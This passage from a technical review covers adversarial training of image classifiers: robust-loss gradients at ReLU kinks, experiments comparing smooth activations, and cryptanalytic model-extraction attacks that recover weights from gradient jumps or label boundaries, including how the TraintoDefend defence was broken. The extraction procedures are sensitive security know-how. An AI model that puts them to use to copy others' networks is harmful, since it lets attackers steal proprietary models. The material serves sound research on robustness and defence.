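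Alternating best responses can cycle without reducing the robust loss. Suppose the loss is $\theta\delta$, where the classifier chooses $\theta$ to minimize it and the attacker chooses $\delta$ to maximize it, both between −1 and 1. If $\delta=1$, the classifier's best response is $\theta=-1$. The attacker then switches to $\delta=-1$, the classifier switches to $\theta=1$, and the attacker returns to $\delta=1$. The robust loss stays at 1, although its minimum, at $\theta=0$, is 0. Ordinary adversarial training takes small steps instead of full best responses, so $\theta$ would stay close to 0 in this example.

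Mianjy and Arora prove a positive result in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*. They bound the number of training iterations for two-layer networks of any width and any starting weights, as long as a linear classifier could separate the data. Raising cross-entropy does not guarantee an error, so their attack instead maximises a lower bound on the classification error, and they prove that PGD converges on this objective. Images such as those in CIFAR-10 do not meet the separability assumption, and the networks are much shallower than modern classifiers.

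### What the measure-zero argument establishes

Mądry and colleagues dismissed the kinks of ReLU and max-pooling because they have measure zero. A similar argument covers the kinks created by the maximum over inputs. The robust loss is locally Lipschitz, so by Rademacher's theorem it has a gradient for almost every choice of weights. Wherever the gradient exists, the slopes in opposite directions are negatives of each other. By Danskin's formula, this is possible only if all worst-case inputs give the same weight gradient. In a smooth network, the disputed corollary is therefore true for almost every choice of weights.

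*Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) extends a theorem of Milgrom and Segal to many parameters. It proves that if the maximum loss and the loss at a worst-case input both have a gradient with respect to the weights, the two gradients are equal.

But a step against the gradient is guaranteed to lower the loss only if the step is short enough. In the example with two inputs, suppose the first loss is higher than the second by $s$. The robust loss then has the gradient $(1,0)$. A short step against this gradient lowers the robust loss, but a step longer than $s/2$ leaves it higher than at the start. Training also tends to create ties between the highest losses, because lowering the highest loss moves it towards the next highest.

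Near-ties seem to be common. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly concentrated, although the adversarial inputs were far apart. Slides from Cevher's seminar *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* report the same pattern. Neither source compares the weight gradients at these inputs. A small step against one gradient raises the loss at the other input only if the two gradients have a negative dot product. Averaging over a batch also reduces the effect of a tie for any single image.

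The argument has a more basic gap for ReLU networks, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Cross-entropy is convex inside each linear region, so some worst-case input lies at a corner formed by pixel limits, kinks or both. If any pixel value is not at a limit, this input lies exactly on a kink, and it can stay on that kink as the weights change.

The earlier example with two pixels shows the consequence if the position of its kink is a trainable weight $\theta$ between −0.1 and 0.1:

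$$F=x_1+0.5\,x_2-3\max(0,\;x_1-\theta).$$

The highest loss is $\theta+0.05$, at $x_1=\theta$ and $x_2=0.1$, so the derivative of the robust loss with respect to $\theta$ is 1. But the derivative of $F$ with respect to $\theta$ is 0 if $x_1<\theta$ and 3 if $x_1>\theta$. No input gives the correct value of 1, and this holds for a whole interval of weights, not just a set of measure zero.

Liang and colleagues use a version of Danskin's theorem for non-smooth losses, which replaces gradients with Clarke subdifferentials. In the example, the subdifferential of $F$ in $\theta$ at the worst-case input is the interval $[0,3]$, which contains the correct value but does not identify it. They also warn that a suboptimal input can give a gradient of zero, which stops training. In the example, the gradient is zero at inputs arbitrarily close to the worst case, and even at the worst case itself if the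 software uses a slope of 0 for ReLU at zero.

The error can partly average out over many updates. PGD with sign steps eventually alternates between the two sides of the kink. If it stops on each side equally often, and $x_1$ is never exactly at the kink, the average derivative is 1.5. With steps proportional to the gradient, $x_1$ would spend two thirds of the time below the kink, because it climbs at a rate of 1 and falls back at a rate of 2. The average would then be exactly 1.

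## Whether smooth activations make networks more robust

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation can make adversarial training more effective, but it does not protect a network by itself. On CIFAR-10, the best smooth activations beat ReLU by two to four percentage points under strong attacks, while several popular ones match it or do worse. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from removing the gradient jump, because activations also differ in steepness, scale, and how they respond to training settings.

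### Smooth networks without adversarial training

Logistic regression is smooth but easy to attack. Suppose such a model gives the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image weights with an average absolute value of 0.05. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 in the worst direction lowers the score by 4.8, which reduces confidence in the correct class from 98% to 31%.

A smooth deep network can be just as vulnerable to attack as a ReLU network. Replacing every ReLU with a sharp enough softplus barely changes the class scores, so any input that clearly fools the ReLU network fools the smooth one too. With the smooth network, the attacker also has a gradient without jumps. The studies below therefore all combine smooth activations with adversarial training.

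### Smooth adversarial training on ImageNet

In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), Xie, Tan and colleagues argued that ReLU's gradient jump harms adversarial training because the training attack finds weaker adversarial inputs and the weight updates are worse. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet against a single PGD step with a perturbation limit of 4/255, then measured robust accuracy with 200 PGD steps and the same limit.

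The first experiment kept ReLU in every forward pass and changed only the backward pass, which used the slope of softplus with a sharpness of 10. BPDA uses the same kind of surrogate to attack a finished network, but here it was part of training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Where training used the softplus slope | No attack | PGD, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| Attack | 68.3 | 34.5 |
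| Weight update | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| Both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

The weight update accounted for more of the gain than the attack did. In a separate test, the surrogate made a one-step attack only slightly stronger against an adversarially trained network, lowering accuracy under attack from 48.7% to 48.0%. Against a normally trained network, it lowered accuracy under attack from 16.9% to 12.9%.

The surrogate slope differs from the true derivative of ReLU, so a "better" gradient here does not mean a more accurate one. The surrogate removes the jump, but it also lets some gradient through units just below their thresholds, where ReLU would block it. The experiment cannot show which of these changes helps.

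Xie and colleagues then used smooth activations in both passes. One of them, SmoothReLU, is zero for negative inputs and $z-\tfrac1\alpha\log(\alpha z+1)$ for positive ones, and each layer learns its own $\alpha$. The next table gives the robust accuracy with each function, in per cent, and the function's largest second derivative, which is the fastest rate at which its slope changes.

| Activation | Largest second derivative | PGD, 200 steps |
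|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none (kink) | 33.0 |
| Softplus, sharpness 10 | 2.5 | 38.7 |
| SmoothReLU | $\alpha$, which starts at 400 | 40.3 |
| ELU, parameter 1 | 1 | 41.1 |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 42.3 |

Accuracy on unperturbed images stayed about the same or rose slightly. Switching to SiLU improved accuracy under attack more than using a much deeper network did, as a 152-layer residual network with ReLU reached only 39.4%. The largest model, EfficientNet-L1 with SiLU, reached 58.6%, 11.6 percentage points above the previous best result, though part of that improvement came from the stronger architecture.

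The ImageNet evaluation used only PGD, not AutoAttack. The attack seems to have converged, because the SiLU network's accuracy fell only from 42.7% after 50 steps to 42.3% after 200. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, PGD defeated this network completely.

The results on CIFAR-10 were less consistent. Xie and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on it, again against one PGD step, and tested them with AutoAttack. Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 percentage points and GELU beat it by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU did significantly worse than ReLU. Their training errors were higher, by 4.1 points for SiLU and 10.6 for ELU, so these networks had trouble fitting the training data.

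### Comparisons on CIFAR-10

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already compared activations under adversarial training in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). They trained networks against a one-step attack and replaced ReLU with several other functions, each of which raised accuracy under some iterative attacks. One of these functions was ReLU6, which clips ReLU at 6. The clipping adds a second kink, so smoothness cannot explain ReLU6's gain.

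Four later studies allow a closer comparison at a limit of 8/255:

- Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained a 28-layer WideResNet against ten PGD steps.
- Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer residual network against ten PGD steps and tested it with 20 steps from five starting points.
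- Yu and colleagues, in *RCR-AF* (2025), trained the same type of network with their clipped softplus and tested it with AutoAttack.
- Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, also used this type of network and AutoAttack, but with a newer training method called DAJAT.

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. The training methods and attacks differ, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

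| Activation | Largest second derivative | Gowal and colleagues | Singla and colleagues | Yu and colleagues (2025) | Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none (kink) | 50.80 | 51.06 | 49.82 | 51.37 |
| Leaky ReLU | none (kink) | 51.00 | – | – | 51.24 |
| Softplus | 0.25 | 50.61 | – | – | – |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 51.40 | 49.41 | 47.45 | 48.08 |
| Mish | 0.64 | – | 49.62 | – | 48.75 |
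| GELU | 0.80 | 50.66 | 50.15 | 49.36 | 51.69 |
| ELU, parameter 1 | 1 | 49.20 | – | – | 43.11 |
| Sharper softplus | 7 to 9 | – | – | 51.96 | 54.57 |
| Sharper SiLU | 7 | – | – | – | 54.79 |

(Mish is a smooth function similar to SiLU. Yu, Su and Zhu list its largest second derivative as 0.362, but the formula gives 0.64 at zero. The 2025 paper gives 47.45% for SiLU in its text and 49.36% in a figure caption.)

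Among the standard activations, ReLU is at or near the top of every column. SiLU, the best activation on ImageNet, came first in one study and fell well behind ReLU in the others. Gowal and colleagues report a spread of ±0.23 points for ReLU, so most of the differences in their column are too small to be meaningful. When they added 500,000 unlabelled images to the training data, SiLU and GELU beat ReLU by about one point each. They concluded that ReLU remained a good choice.

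Dang and colleagues compared eleven activations in 2025 and found that the ranking depended on the learning-rate schedule. With a fixed learning rate, ReLU scored 67.96% and softplus 49.72%. With a learning rate that fell during training, ReLU scored 50.67% and softplus 58.86%. This is weak evidence about robustness, because the only attack in the comparison was FGSM and the test images had random noise added. The GELU network scored only about 38% under FGSM, whereas GELU networks in the other studies kept about 50% under much stronger attacks. This suggests that the training settings did not suit GELU.

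Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, can also change how activations rank. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) credits this observation to Pang and colleagues, and so chose a suitable weight decay for each activation. With these settings and more advanced training methods, smooth activations, especially SiLU, gave meaningful improvements over ReLU. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) summarises earlier work that found adversarial training needs more weight decay than ordinary training. Gowal and colleagues found that removing weight decay from their ReLU network lowered its score by 5.06 points, far more than any change of activation in their comparison.

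### Low curvature and overfitting

Singla and colleagues proposed that the curvature of the activation matters, not whether it is smooth. They measure curvature by the largest second derivative. For a network with one hidden layer and output $w_2\cdot\sigma(W_1x)$, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input is

$$W_1^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma''(W_1x)\odot w_2\big)\,W_1,$$

so an activation with a larger $\sigma''$ tends to make the output curve more. If the output curves upwards, an attacker who wants to raise it has less far to go. Suppose that the output must rise by $c$ to change the predicted class, that its gradient has length $g$, and that the matrix has largest eigenvalue $\nu$. In a second-order approximation, the attacker must then move a distance of at least

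$$\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right).$$

With $c=g=1$, the bound is 0.73 for $\nu=1$ and 0.36 for $\nu=10$, compared with 1 for a linear function. In trained networks, the largest eigenvalue was indeed higher for activations with more curvature. But the bound assumes that $c$ and $g$ stay fixed, and a different activation can change both.

The experiments show a clear effect on robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on the test images. The next table gives robust accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The last column uses the weights that did best on separate validation images during training.

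| Activation | Largest second derivative | Training images, end of training | Test images, end of training | Test images, best point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT, $z\tanh z$ | 2 | 93.58 | 18.62 | 22.48 |
| ReLU | none (kink) | 79.87 | 18.81 | 25.91 |
| GELU | 0.80 | 57.96 | 21.56 | 26.33 |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 37.81 | 24.29 | 25.82 |

SiLU beats ReLU by 5.5 points at the end of training, but stopping early removes the difference. On CIFAR-10, SiLU narrows the gap between training and test accuracy only by lowering training accuracy from 82.46% to 56.15%. Its final test accuracy is slightly lower than ReLU's.

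Networks with LiSHT, a smooth activation, can overfit even more than networks with ReLU. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, because LiSHT resembles the absolute value. Its slope rises from about −1 to 1, while the slopes of the other functions rise from about 0 to 1.

Singla and colleagues also report that leaky ReLU avoids robust overfitting if its two slopes are similar enough. Leaky ReLU still has a kink, so smoothness is not necessary for this benefit. But the difference between the slopes is the size of the unit's gradient jump, so the result is consistent with smaller jumps being better. A leaky ReLU with similar slopes is also almost linear, which may instead explain the benefit by making it harder for the network to memorise the training images.

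### The largest second derivative as a tuning parameter

Yu, Su and Zhu varied curvature using three families of smooth activations, each with a sharpness $\alpha$ that ranged from 1 to 50. The first is softplus with sharpness $\alpha$, whose largest second derivative is $\alpha/4$. The second is $z\,\sigma(\alpha z)$, a version of SiLU whose largest second derivative is $\alpha/2$. The third is $z$ times the derivative of the second, and its largest second derivative is $\alpha$.

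Robust accuracy was highest when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and fell on both sides of that range. The three families gave almost the same curve for values below 15. The pattern also held for a 28-layer WideResNet, for CIFAR-100 and for three methods of adversarial training, all tested with AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

The best function listed is $z\,\sigma(\alpha z)$ with $\alpha=14$, which has a robust accuracy of 54.79%. With $\alpha=1$, the same formula is SiLU, which scored 48.08%. The slope of SiLU rises from 0 to 1 as $z$ goes from −1.28 to 1.28, but with $\alpha=14$ this happens between −0.09 and 0.09. The best function is therefore smooth but much closer to ReLU than SiLU is.

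Each setting was trained only once. The 3.4-point lead over ReLU is much larger than the spread Gowal and colleagues measured between runs, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But choosing the best sharpness from many runs exaggerates the lead, and the standard activations were not tuned the same way, even though GELU, for example, also has a sharper version.

Yu and colleagues (2025) found a similar optimum. Their clipped softplus did best at $\alpha=36$, which corresponds to a largest second derivative of 9. At that setting, clipping creates a kink at an input of about 1.85. If the units' inputs follow a standard normal distribution, about 3% of them lie above the kink. The network still beat ReLU by 2.14 points, so an activation can improve on ReLU even if it has an equally large gradient jump at a different input.

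### Curvature in the weights

Yu, Su and Zhu explain their optimum by the curvature of the loss in the weights, not in the input. For a network with one hidden layer and squared loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the weight from input $x_j$ to unit $i$ is

$$\big(v_i\,\sigma'(z_i)\,x_j\big)^2+(f-y)\,v_i\,\sigma''(z_i)\,x_j^2,$$

where $v_i$ is the unit's output weight. They argue that a large $\sigma''$ makes the loss sharper around the trained weights, which earlier work links to worse performance on new images. A small $\sigma''$, in their view, makes the network too close to linear to learn complex functions. They measured this curvature and found that it was lowest when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. However, they measured it only in networks trained without attacks, so the link to robustness is indirect.

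A rescaling argument casts doubt on both halves of this explanation. The sharper version of SiLU satisfies

$$z\,\sigma(\alpha z)=\frac1\alpha\,\mathrm{SiLU}(\alpha z).$$

An 18-layer residual network with ordinary SiLU can therefore compute the same function as one with $\alpha=14$. Its batch normalisation layers multiply every number entering an activation by 14, and its last layer divides by 14. This needs no new parameters, because batch normalisation already has trainable gains and offsets. The two networks have the same gradient and curvature with respect to the input, and the same adversarial inputs fool both.

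A low second derivative in the activation does not limit which functions the network can represent, but it changes where training starts and how far the weights must move. The gains usually start at 1, and weight decay discourages values as large as 14. This could explain why the ranking of activations depends so much on weight decay and the learning rate. Curvature in the weights cannot determine robustness by itself either, because rescaling the weights changes that curvature without changing the function.

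### Which explanation fits the experiments

If smooth activations help mainly by strengthening the training attack, their advantage should shrink when the attack takes more steps. The robust accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' ReLU network rose from 33.48% with one attack step during training to 50.80% with ten and 51.31% with sixteen. At ten steps, a stronger attack could add little more, and SiLU added only 0.60 points. But on ImageNet, Xie and colleagues found that a second attack step raised the ReLU network's robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, while SiLU raised it by 9.3. A stronger attack can therefore explain only a small part of the ImageNet gain.

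Dang and colleagues varied the activation and the number of attack steps. CELU beat ReLU by 6.8 points with 7 steps, 8.9 with 14 and 7.0 with 21, so its advantage was no smaller with 21 steps than with 7. This is only suggestive because their evaluation was weak, and repeating the experiment with AutoAttack would be a much better test.

The explanation that smooth activations improve the weight updates fits the backward-pass experiment better, since smoothing the gradients for the updates alone gave 2.8 of the 3.9 points gained by smoothing them for both the updates and the attack. But it does not easily explain why ReLU remains so competitive on CIFAR-10, where Latorre and colleagues also found that PGD training still works best with ReLU and batch normalisation.

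Curvature alone does not explain all the results. On ImageNet, SiLU did better than softplus with sharpness 10, although the largest second derivative is 0.5 for SiLU and 2.5 for softplus. On CIFAR-10, Yu, Su and Zhu found that robust accuracy rises with the largest second derivative until that value reaches about 4. The best value evidently depends on the training setup, which is consistent with the rescaling argument.

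A smooth activation can improve robustness without producing negative outputs. SmoothReLU outputs zero for every negative input, as ReLU does, yet it beat ReLU by 7.3 points on ImageNet. Leaky ReLU has negative outputs but scored about the same as ReLU in both CIFAR-10 studies that included it, so negative outputs do little on their own. SiLU beat SmoothReLU by another 2 points, which could still come from its negative outputs or from other differences between the two functions.

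The most direct test of the jump in the gradient compares ELU with CELU. Both have negative outputs that level off at $-\alpha$, but only ELU has a kink when $\alpha$ is not 1. When Xie and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 on ImageNet, robust accuracy fell by 7.9 points with ELU and by only 0.5 with CELU. ELU's larger loss may come from the kink, but it may also come from a steeper slope. With $\alpha=2$, ELU's slope just below zero is 2, while CELU's never exceeds 1, and a steeper activation can amplify perturbations at every layer. A fairer test would change the size of the jump while keeping the largest slope fixed.

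### The gain compared with other improvements

In the most robust models, extra data and larger networks contributed more to robustness than the choice of activation. Gowal and colleagues found that adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised the ReLU network's robust accuracy by 7.6 points, and that using a larger network raised it by up to 2.4. SiLU alone added 1.13 points in the comparison with extra data. Their final model combined all three changes with other improvements and reached 65.88% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 6.35 points above the previous best.

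Amini and colleagues later applied MeanSparse to the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, which already had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. That is another 7.8 points higher, a gain more than twice the largest lead over ReLU in the CIFAR-10 comparisons above.

Trying a smooth activation still takes little extra compute. In a timing test by Yu, Su and Zhu, training with the adjustable softplus took 7% longer than with ReLU and used 36% more memory.

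## How kinks affect attacks on weights, explanations and training data

Kinks are mostly a small nuisance for an attacker who changes an image, but they are the main source of information for one who wants to copy a network's weights, because the gradient jump at a kink is proportional to the weight vector of the unit that switches. Kinks obstruct attacks that need the derivative of a gradient, such as attacks on explanations, although using a smooth surrogate usually avoids this problem. In attacks that recover training data, ReLU makes the usual search harder, but the zeros it produces can reveal the data exactly.

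### Reading a weight vector from a kink

In model extraction, an attacker works out a network's weights from its outputs on chosen inputs. The resulting copy may be valuable in itself, and it gives the attacker exact gradients for evasion attacks. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, extracted networks with 50,000 to 400,000 parameters and made adversarial images on the copies. All of these images transferred to the originals.

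Take a network with one hidden layer,

$$F(x)=c+\sum_j v_j\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

When unit $j$ switches on, the gradient jumps by $v_jw_j$. An attacker can therefore recover the unit's weight vector, up to an unknown factor, by measuring the gradient on both sides of the kink and subtracting. The bias follows from the kink's location $x^*$, since $w_j\cdot x^*+b_j=0$.

To find the kinks, the attacker varies the input along a straight line. Each first-layer unit switches once on an infinitely long line, unless the line runs parallel to the unit's boundary. Jagielski and colleagues measure the slope at both ends of an interval, extend the two straight lines until they meet, and query the network there. If the output matches the value where the lines meet, the interval almost certainly contains one kink, at exactly that point. If not, it contains several, and the attacker splits it. This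 method needs fewer queries than bisection, which takes several for every extra digit of a kink's position.

The two-unit network from the section on jump sizes shows the whole procedure. The attacker sees only its output, which is

$$F=2\max(0,\;x_1+2x_2-1)+\max(0,\;3x_1-x_2+0.4).$$

Suppose the attacker fixes $x_2=0.1$ and varies $x_1$. At $x_1=-1$ the output is 0 with slope 0, and at $x_1=1$ it is 3.7 with slope 5. The tangent lines at these points meet at $x_1=0.26$ with a predicted output of 0, but the network returns 1.08, so the interval must contain more than one kink. The attacker splits the interval at 0 and repeats the test on each half. The tangent lines at $x_1=0$ and $x_1=1$ meet at $x_1=0.8$ with a predicted output of 2.7, which matches the network's output. The other half gives a kink at $x_1=-0.1$. The attacker then measures the full gradient on each side of both kinks.

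| Kink | Gradient before | Gradient after | Jump | Boundary recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1) | (3, −1) | (5, 3) | (2, 4) | $x_1+2x_2-1=0$ |
| (−0.1, 0.1) | (0, 0) | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | $3x_1-x_2+0.4=0$ |

The size of the unknown factor does not matter, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its output weight leaves the function unchanged. The sign does matter, but it cannot be recovered from the jump alone. Since $\max(0,-z)=\max(0,z)-z$, reversing the signs of the unit's incoming weights and bias leaves the kink and the jump unchanged but changes the network's output by a linear function.

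In the example, the attacker can determine the sign by moving in the direction $(1,3)$, which changes the first unit's input but not the second's. From $(0.8,0.1)$, a move of $(0.01,0.03)$ raises the output by 0.14, while the opposite move has no effect. The first unit is therefore active when $x_1+2x_2$ exceeds 1. Once the hidden layer is known, the attacker can find the output weights by solving a linear system.

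Jagielski and colleagues needed about 12 queries per parameter to copy networks trained on MNIST. A network with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and the copy gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 parameters, it took 1.2 million queries, and the labels agreed on 99.98% of the images. The first-layer weights were correct to 23 bits on average. About one gradient estimate in 10,000 was wrong, which made the corresponding unit's bias wrong too, so copies of larger networks had more errors.

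### Why the attack needs precise outputs

Piecewise linearity also helps the attacker measure derivatives. Inside a linear region, the slope between two points equals the derivative apart from rounding error, whereas on a curved function it only approximates the derivative. The attacker can therefore take steps up to the distance to the next kink.

In the earlier example with 100,000 units, that distance was about 0.00001. If the output is near 1, rounding it to a 64-bit number causes an error of about $10^{-16}$, which becomes an error of about $10^{-11}$ in a slope measured over that distance. With 32-bit outputs, the error in the slope is about 0.006. Under the earlier rough assumptions, one unit changes the gradient by about 0.0045 of its length, so the rounding error would hide the jump. With 16-bit outputs, the measured slope would be meaningless.

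Errors also grow from layer to layer. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used finite differences to recover the first layer to about 20 bits of precision, an error of roughly $10^{-6}$. By the second layer the error had grown to $10^{-4}$, which could make the third impossible to recover. They added a refinement step that doubles the number of correct bits in the layers already extracted.

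### Deeper networks and the missing signs

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov attack a network much as cryptographers attack a cipher, removing one layer at a time. Kinks from all layers appear along the search line, so the attacker must first identify those from the first layer. Two kinks on the same first-layer unit give the same weight direction because the unit's boundary is flat. A deeper unit's boundary bends, so two kinks on it usually give unrelated directions. Directions that recur therefore belong to the first layer.

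Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute its outputs and treat them as the inputs to the second layer. On average, half of these outputs are zero near any given kink, so the second-layer weights that multiply them have no effect on the jump. The attacker therefore has to combine partial weight vectors from several kinks of the same unit, using the entries they share to match their scales.

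This attack extracted a network with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters using about 370,000 queries. The worst error in the copy's output was about $7\times10^{-13}$. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 units and 100,480 parameters took about 3 million queries, and the worst error was about $4\times10^{-8}$.

Unknown signs kept the attack from going further. In a layer wider than the ones before it, there may be no input change that isolates one unit. The attack then has to try every combination of signs, which means $2^{256}$ combinations for 256 units.

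*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaces this search with a statistical test. At a kink of the target unit, the attacker makes a small input change that shifts this unit's pre-activation a lot and the other units' less, then makes the opposite change. The output usually responds more on the side where the unit is on, because an inactive unit passes nothing to later layers. The test can be wrong at a single kink, so the attacker takes a vote over 200 kinks.

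They tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.25 million parameters. The method would recover all the signs in about 32 minutes on a 256-core computer when combined with two faster algebraic methods for the first two layers and the last. In the five middle layers, the vote was wrong for only three of 1,280 units. All three had low confidence, so they were marked for a second attempt.

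The experiments covered only the signs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues rely on the 2020 method for the weight directions, so they did not extract the whole network from its outputs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), a paper on gated networks, notes that later work found recovering directions to be the main bottleneck once recovering signs took little computation.

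### Extraction from labels alone

Many services return only a label. The output is then constant almost everywhere, so its slope is zero on both sides of a ReLU kink. But the kinks still bend the boundary between two classes, which is flat inside each linear region and changes direction where it crosses into the next. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, follow this boundary until it bends, and use the bends in place of the kinks they cannot see.

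Suppose the two-unit network returns "low" when $F$ is below 2, "medium" when it is between 2 and 2.7, and "high" when it is above 2.7. The boundary between "low" and "medium" bends at $(0.6,0.2)$, and the boundary between "medium" and "high" bends at $(0.8,0.1)$. The line through these two points is $x_1+2x_2=1$, which is where the first unit switches. The attacker has found that unit's weights, up to the usual factor, using only the labels.

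With $d$ inputs, each bend reveals a flat piece of dimension $d-2$ that lies inside the unit's boundary. Two different pieces from the same first-layer unit generally determine the whole hyperplane. To find the signs, the attacker walks along the decision boundary in both directions from a bend and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. On average, this distance is shorter on the side where the target unit is on, because changes in its output help switch later units.

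Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden units and 935,370 parameters. They usually recovered the weights to 18 bits or more, in about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with GPU support. They estimate that recovering the signs would take another 8.5 hours. But they assumed that the earlier layers were known exactly, and they computed gradients from the network's own weights instead of estimating them from labels. Their timing also excludes grouping the bends by unit, which would have taken weeks with a simple method. The experiment shows that each step can work, but it doesn't establish that an outsider could run the attack.

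Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, also dispute the theoretical claim that the attack needs only polynomially many queries. A unit that is always on has no kink in the region the attacker can reach, so the attacker cannot use one to recover its weights. Its output still affects every later layer, and ignoring it causes errors that stop the attack. Units that are always off do not cause these errors because they contribute nothing to later layers. In trained networks, the paper found that the number of queries needed to switch some units grew exponentially with depth.

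Their remedy is to recover the missing information from kinks in the next layer, whose inputs include the always-on unit. The copy then matches the original as long as the unit stays on. A follow-up by the same researchers, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), runs the complete attack on networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 units. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. These networks are much smaller than the one from 2024, and their size is a better guide to what attackers can do without shortcuts.

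The next table compares the main results. The "raw score" is the network's output before any rounding or conversion to a label.

| Attack | Units per hidden layer | Parameters | Attacker sees | What the experiment recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues (2019) | 128 | about 100,000 | raw scores | all weights |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) | 40, 20 | 4,020 | raw score | all weights |
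| Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2023) | 256 in each of 8 layers | 1,249,802 | raw scores | signs only |
| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) | 256, 256, 256, 64 | 935,370 | label | each layer, given the earlier ones |

### Defences that hide or mix the kinks

One defence is to add kinks unrelated to the original weights. Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga (2020), in *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, insert small convolutional networks between the layers. Each one approximately copies its input to its output, so predictions barely change, but its ReLU units add new boundaries that the attacker has to distinguish from the original ones. A network trained only to copy accurately could keep its units far from their thresholds, or place its boundaries almost on top of existing ones, so an attacker might never notice the new boundaries. Chabanne and colleagues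 therefore train the inserted networks to add a little random noise.

Rounding the outputs hides small changes in slope. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that an adaptive attack by Noman and colleagues overcame this defence by measuring slopes over longer intervals. Longer intervals work best in small networks, where kinks are farther apart.

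Wu and colleagues themselves broke TraintoDefend, a defence that Kurian and Aysu proposed in 2025. It adds a penalty during training that pulls the weight vectors of chosen pairs of units towards each other. The idea is that similar units will switch together. If units $i$ and $j$ both switch between the attacker's two measurements, the jump is a mixture,

$$\pm c_iw_i\pm c_jw_j,$$

and reveals neither weight vector. ($c_i$ and $c_j$ are the effects of the two units on the output.) Existing attacks failed against the protected networks within a limit of 48 hours.

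But similar weights do not make two units switch at the same input. If the attacker measures at a distance $\varepsilon$ on either side of a kink of unit $i$, in direction $\delta$, unit $j$ also switches only if

$$|z_j(x)|<\varepsilon\,|w_j\cdot\delta|,$$

where $z_j(x)$ is its pre-activation at the kink (for units in the first layer). Unless $z_j(x)$ is exactly zero, a short enough step avoids the second boundary. Wu and colleagues checked six protected MNIST networks, with 116,254 to 301,632 measurements each. For steps of $10^{-4.5}$ or less, no measurement crossed two first-layer boundaries. Even with a step of $10^{-3}$, the share was at most 3.4%.

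The old attack failed at a later stage, when it grouped kinks by unit. It treated two weight vectors as the same if enough of their normalised entries agreed (ten of 784 for MNIST). In protected networks, this merged all first-layer units into one group. Wu and colleagues' new rule, SimBreak, finds the single factor that best matches two vectors across all the entries they share, then checks that the same factor also matches their biases. The share of first-layer units recovered rose from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with a relative error of at most $2\times10^{-7}$.

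The test used networks with only 8 to 64 units per layer and covered weight directions in the first layer, not full extraction. Even this limited result removes the barrier that the defence was supposed to create. As with gradient masking, the defence had seemed secure because an attack that had not been adapted to it failed.

### How far extraction reaches

Some ReLU networks are impossible to extract efficiently. Jagielski and colleagues construct a network with $3k$ hidden units whose output is non-zero on at most one in $p^k$ inputs, where $p$ is the number of values each input can take. For 8-bit pixels and only 30 units, that is one in $256^{10}$, or about one in $10^{24}$. An attacker who doesn't find that region can't see its kinks. Training is unlikely to produce such a network, but the example shows that every efficient attack depends on assumptions about the weights.

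Published extraction attacks mostly target small, fully connected networks evaluated in 64-bit arithmetic. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes them as inapplicable to its own larger convolutional networks, which run in 16-bit arithmetic. The paper also describes an attack by Coqueret and colleagues that extends extraction beyond fully connected networks by using electromagnetic measurements to detect whether individual ReLU units are on. These measurements require physical access to the hardware.

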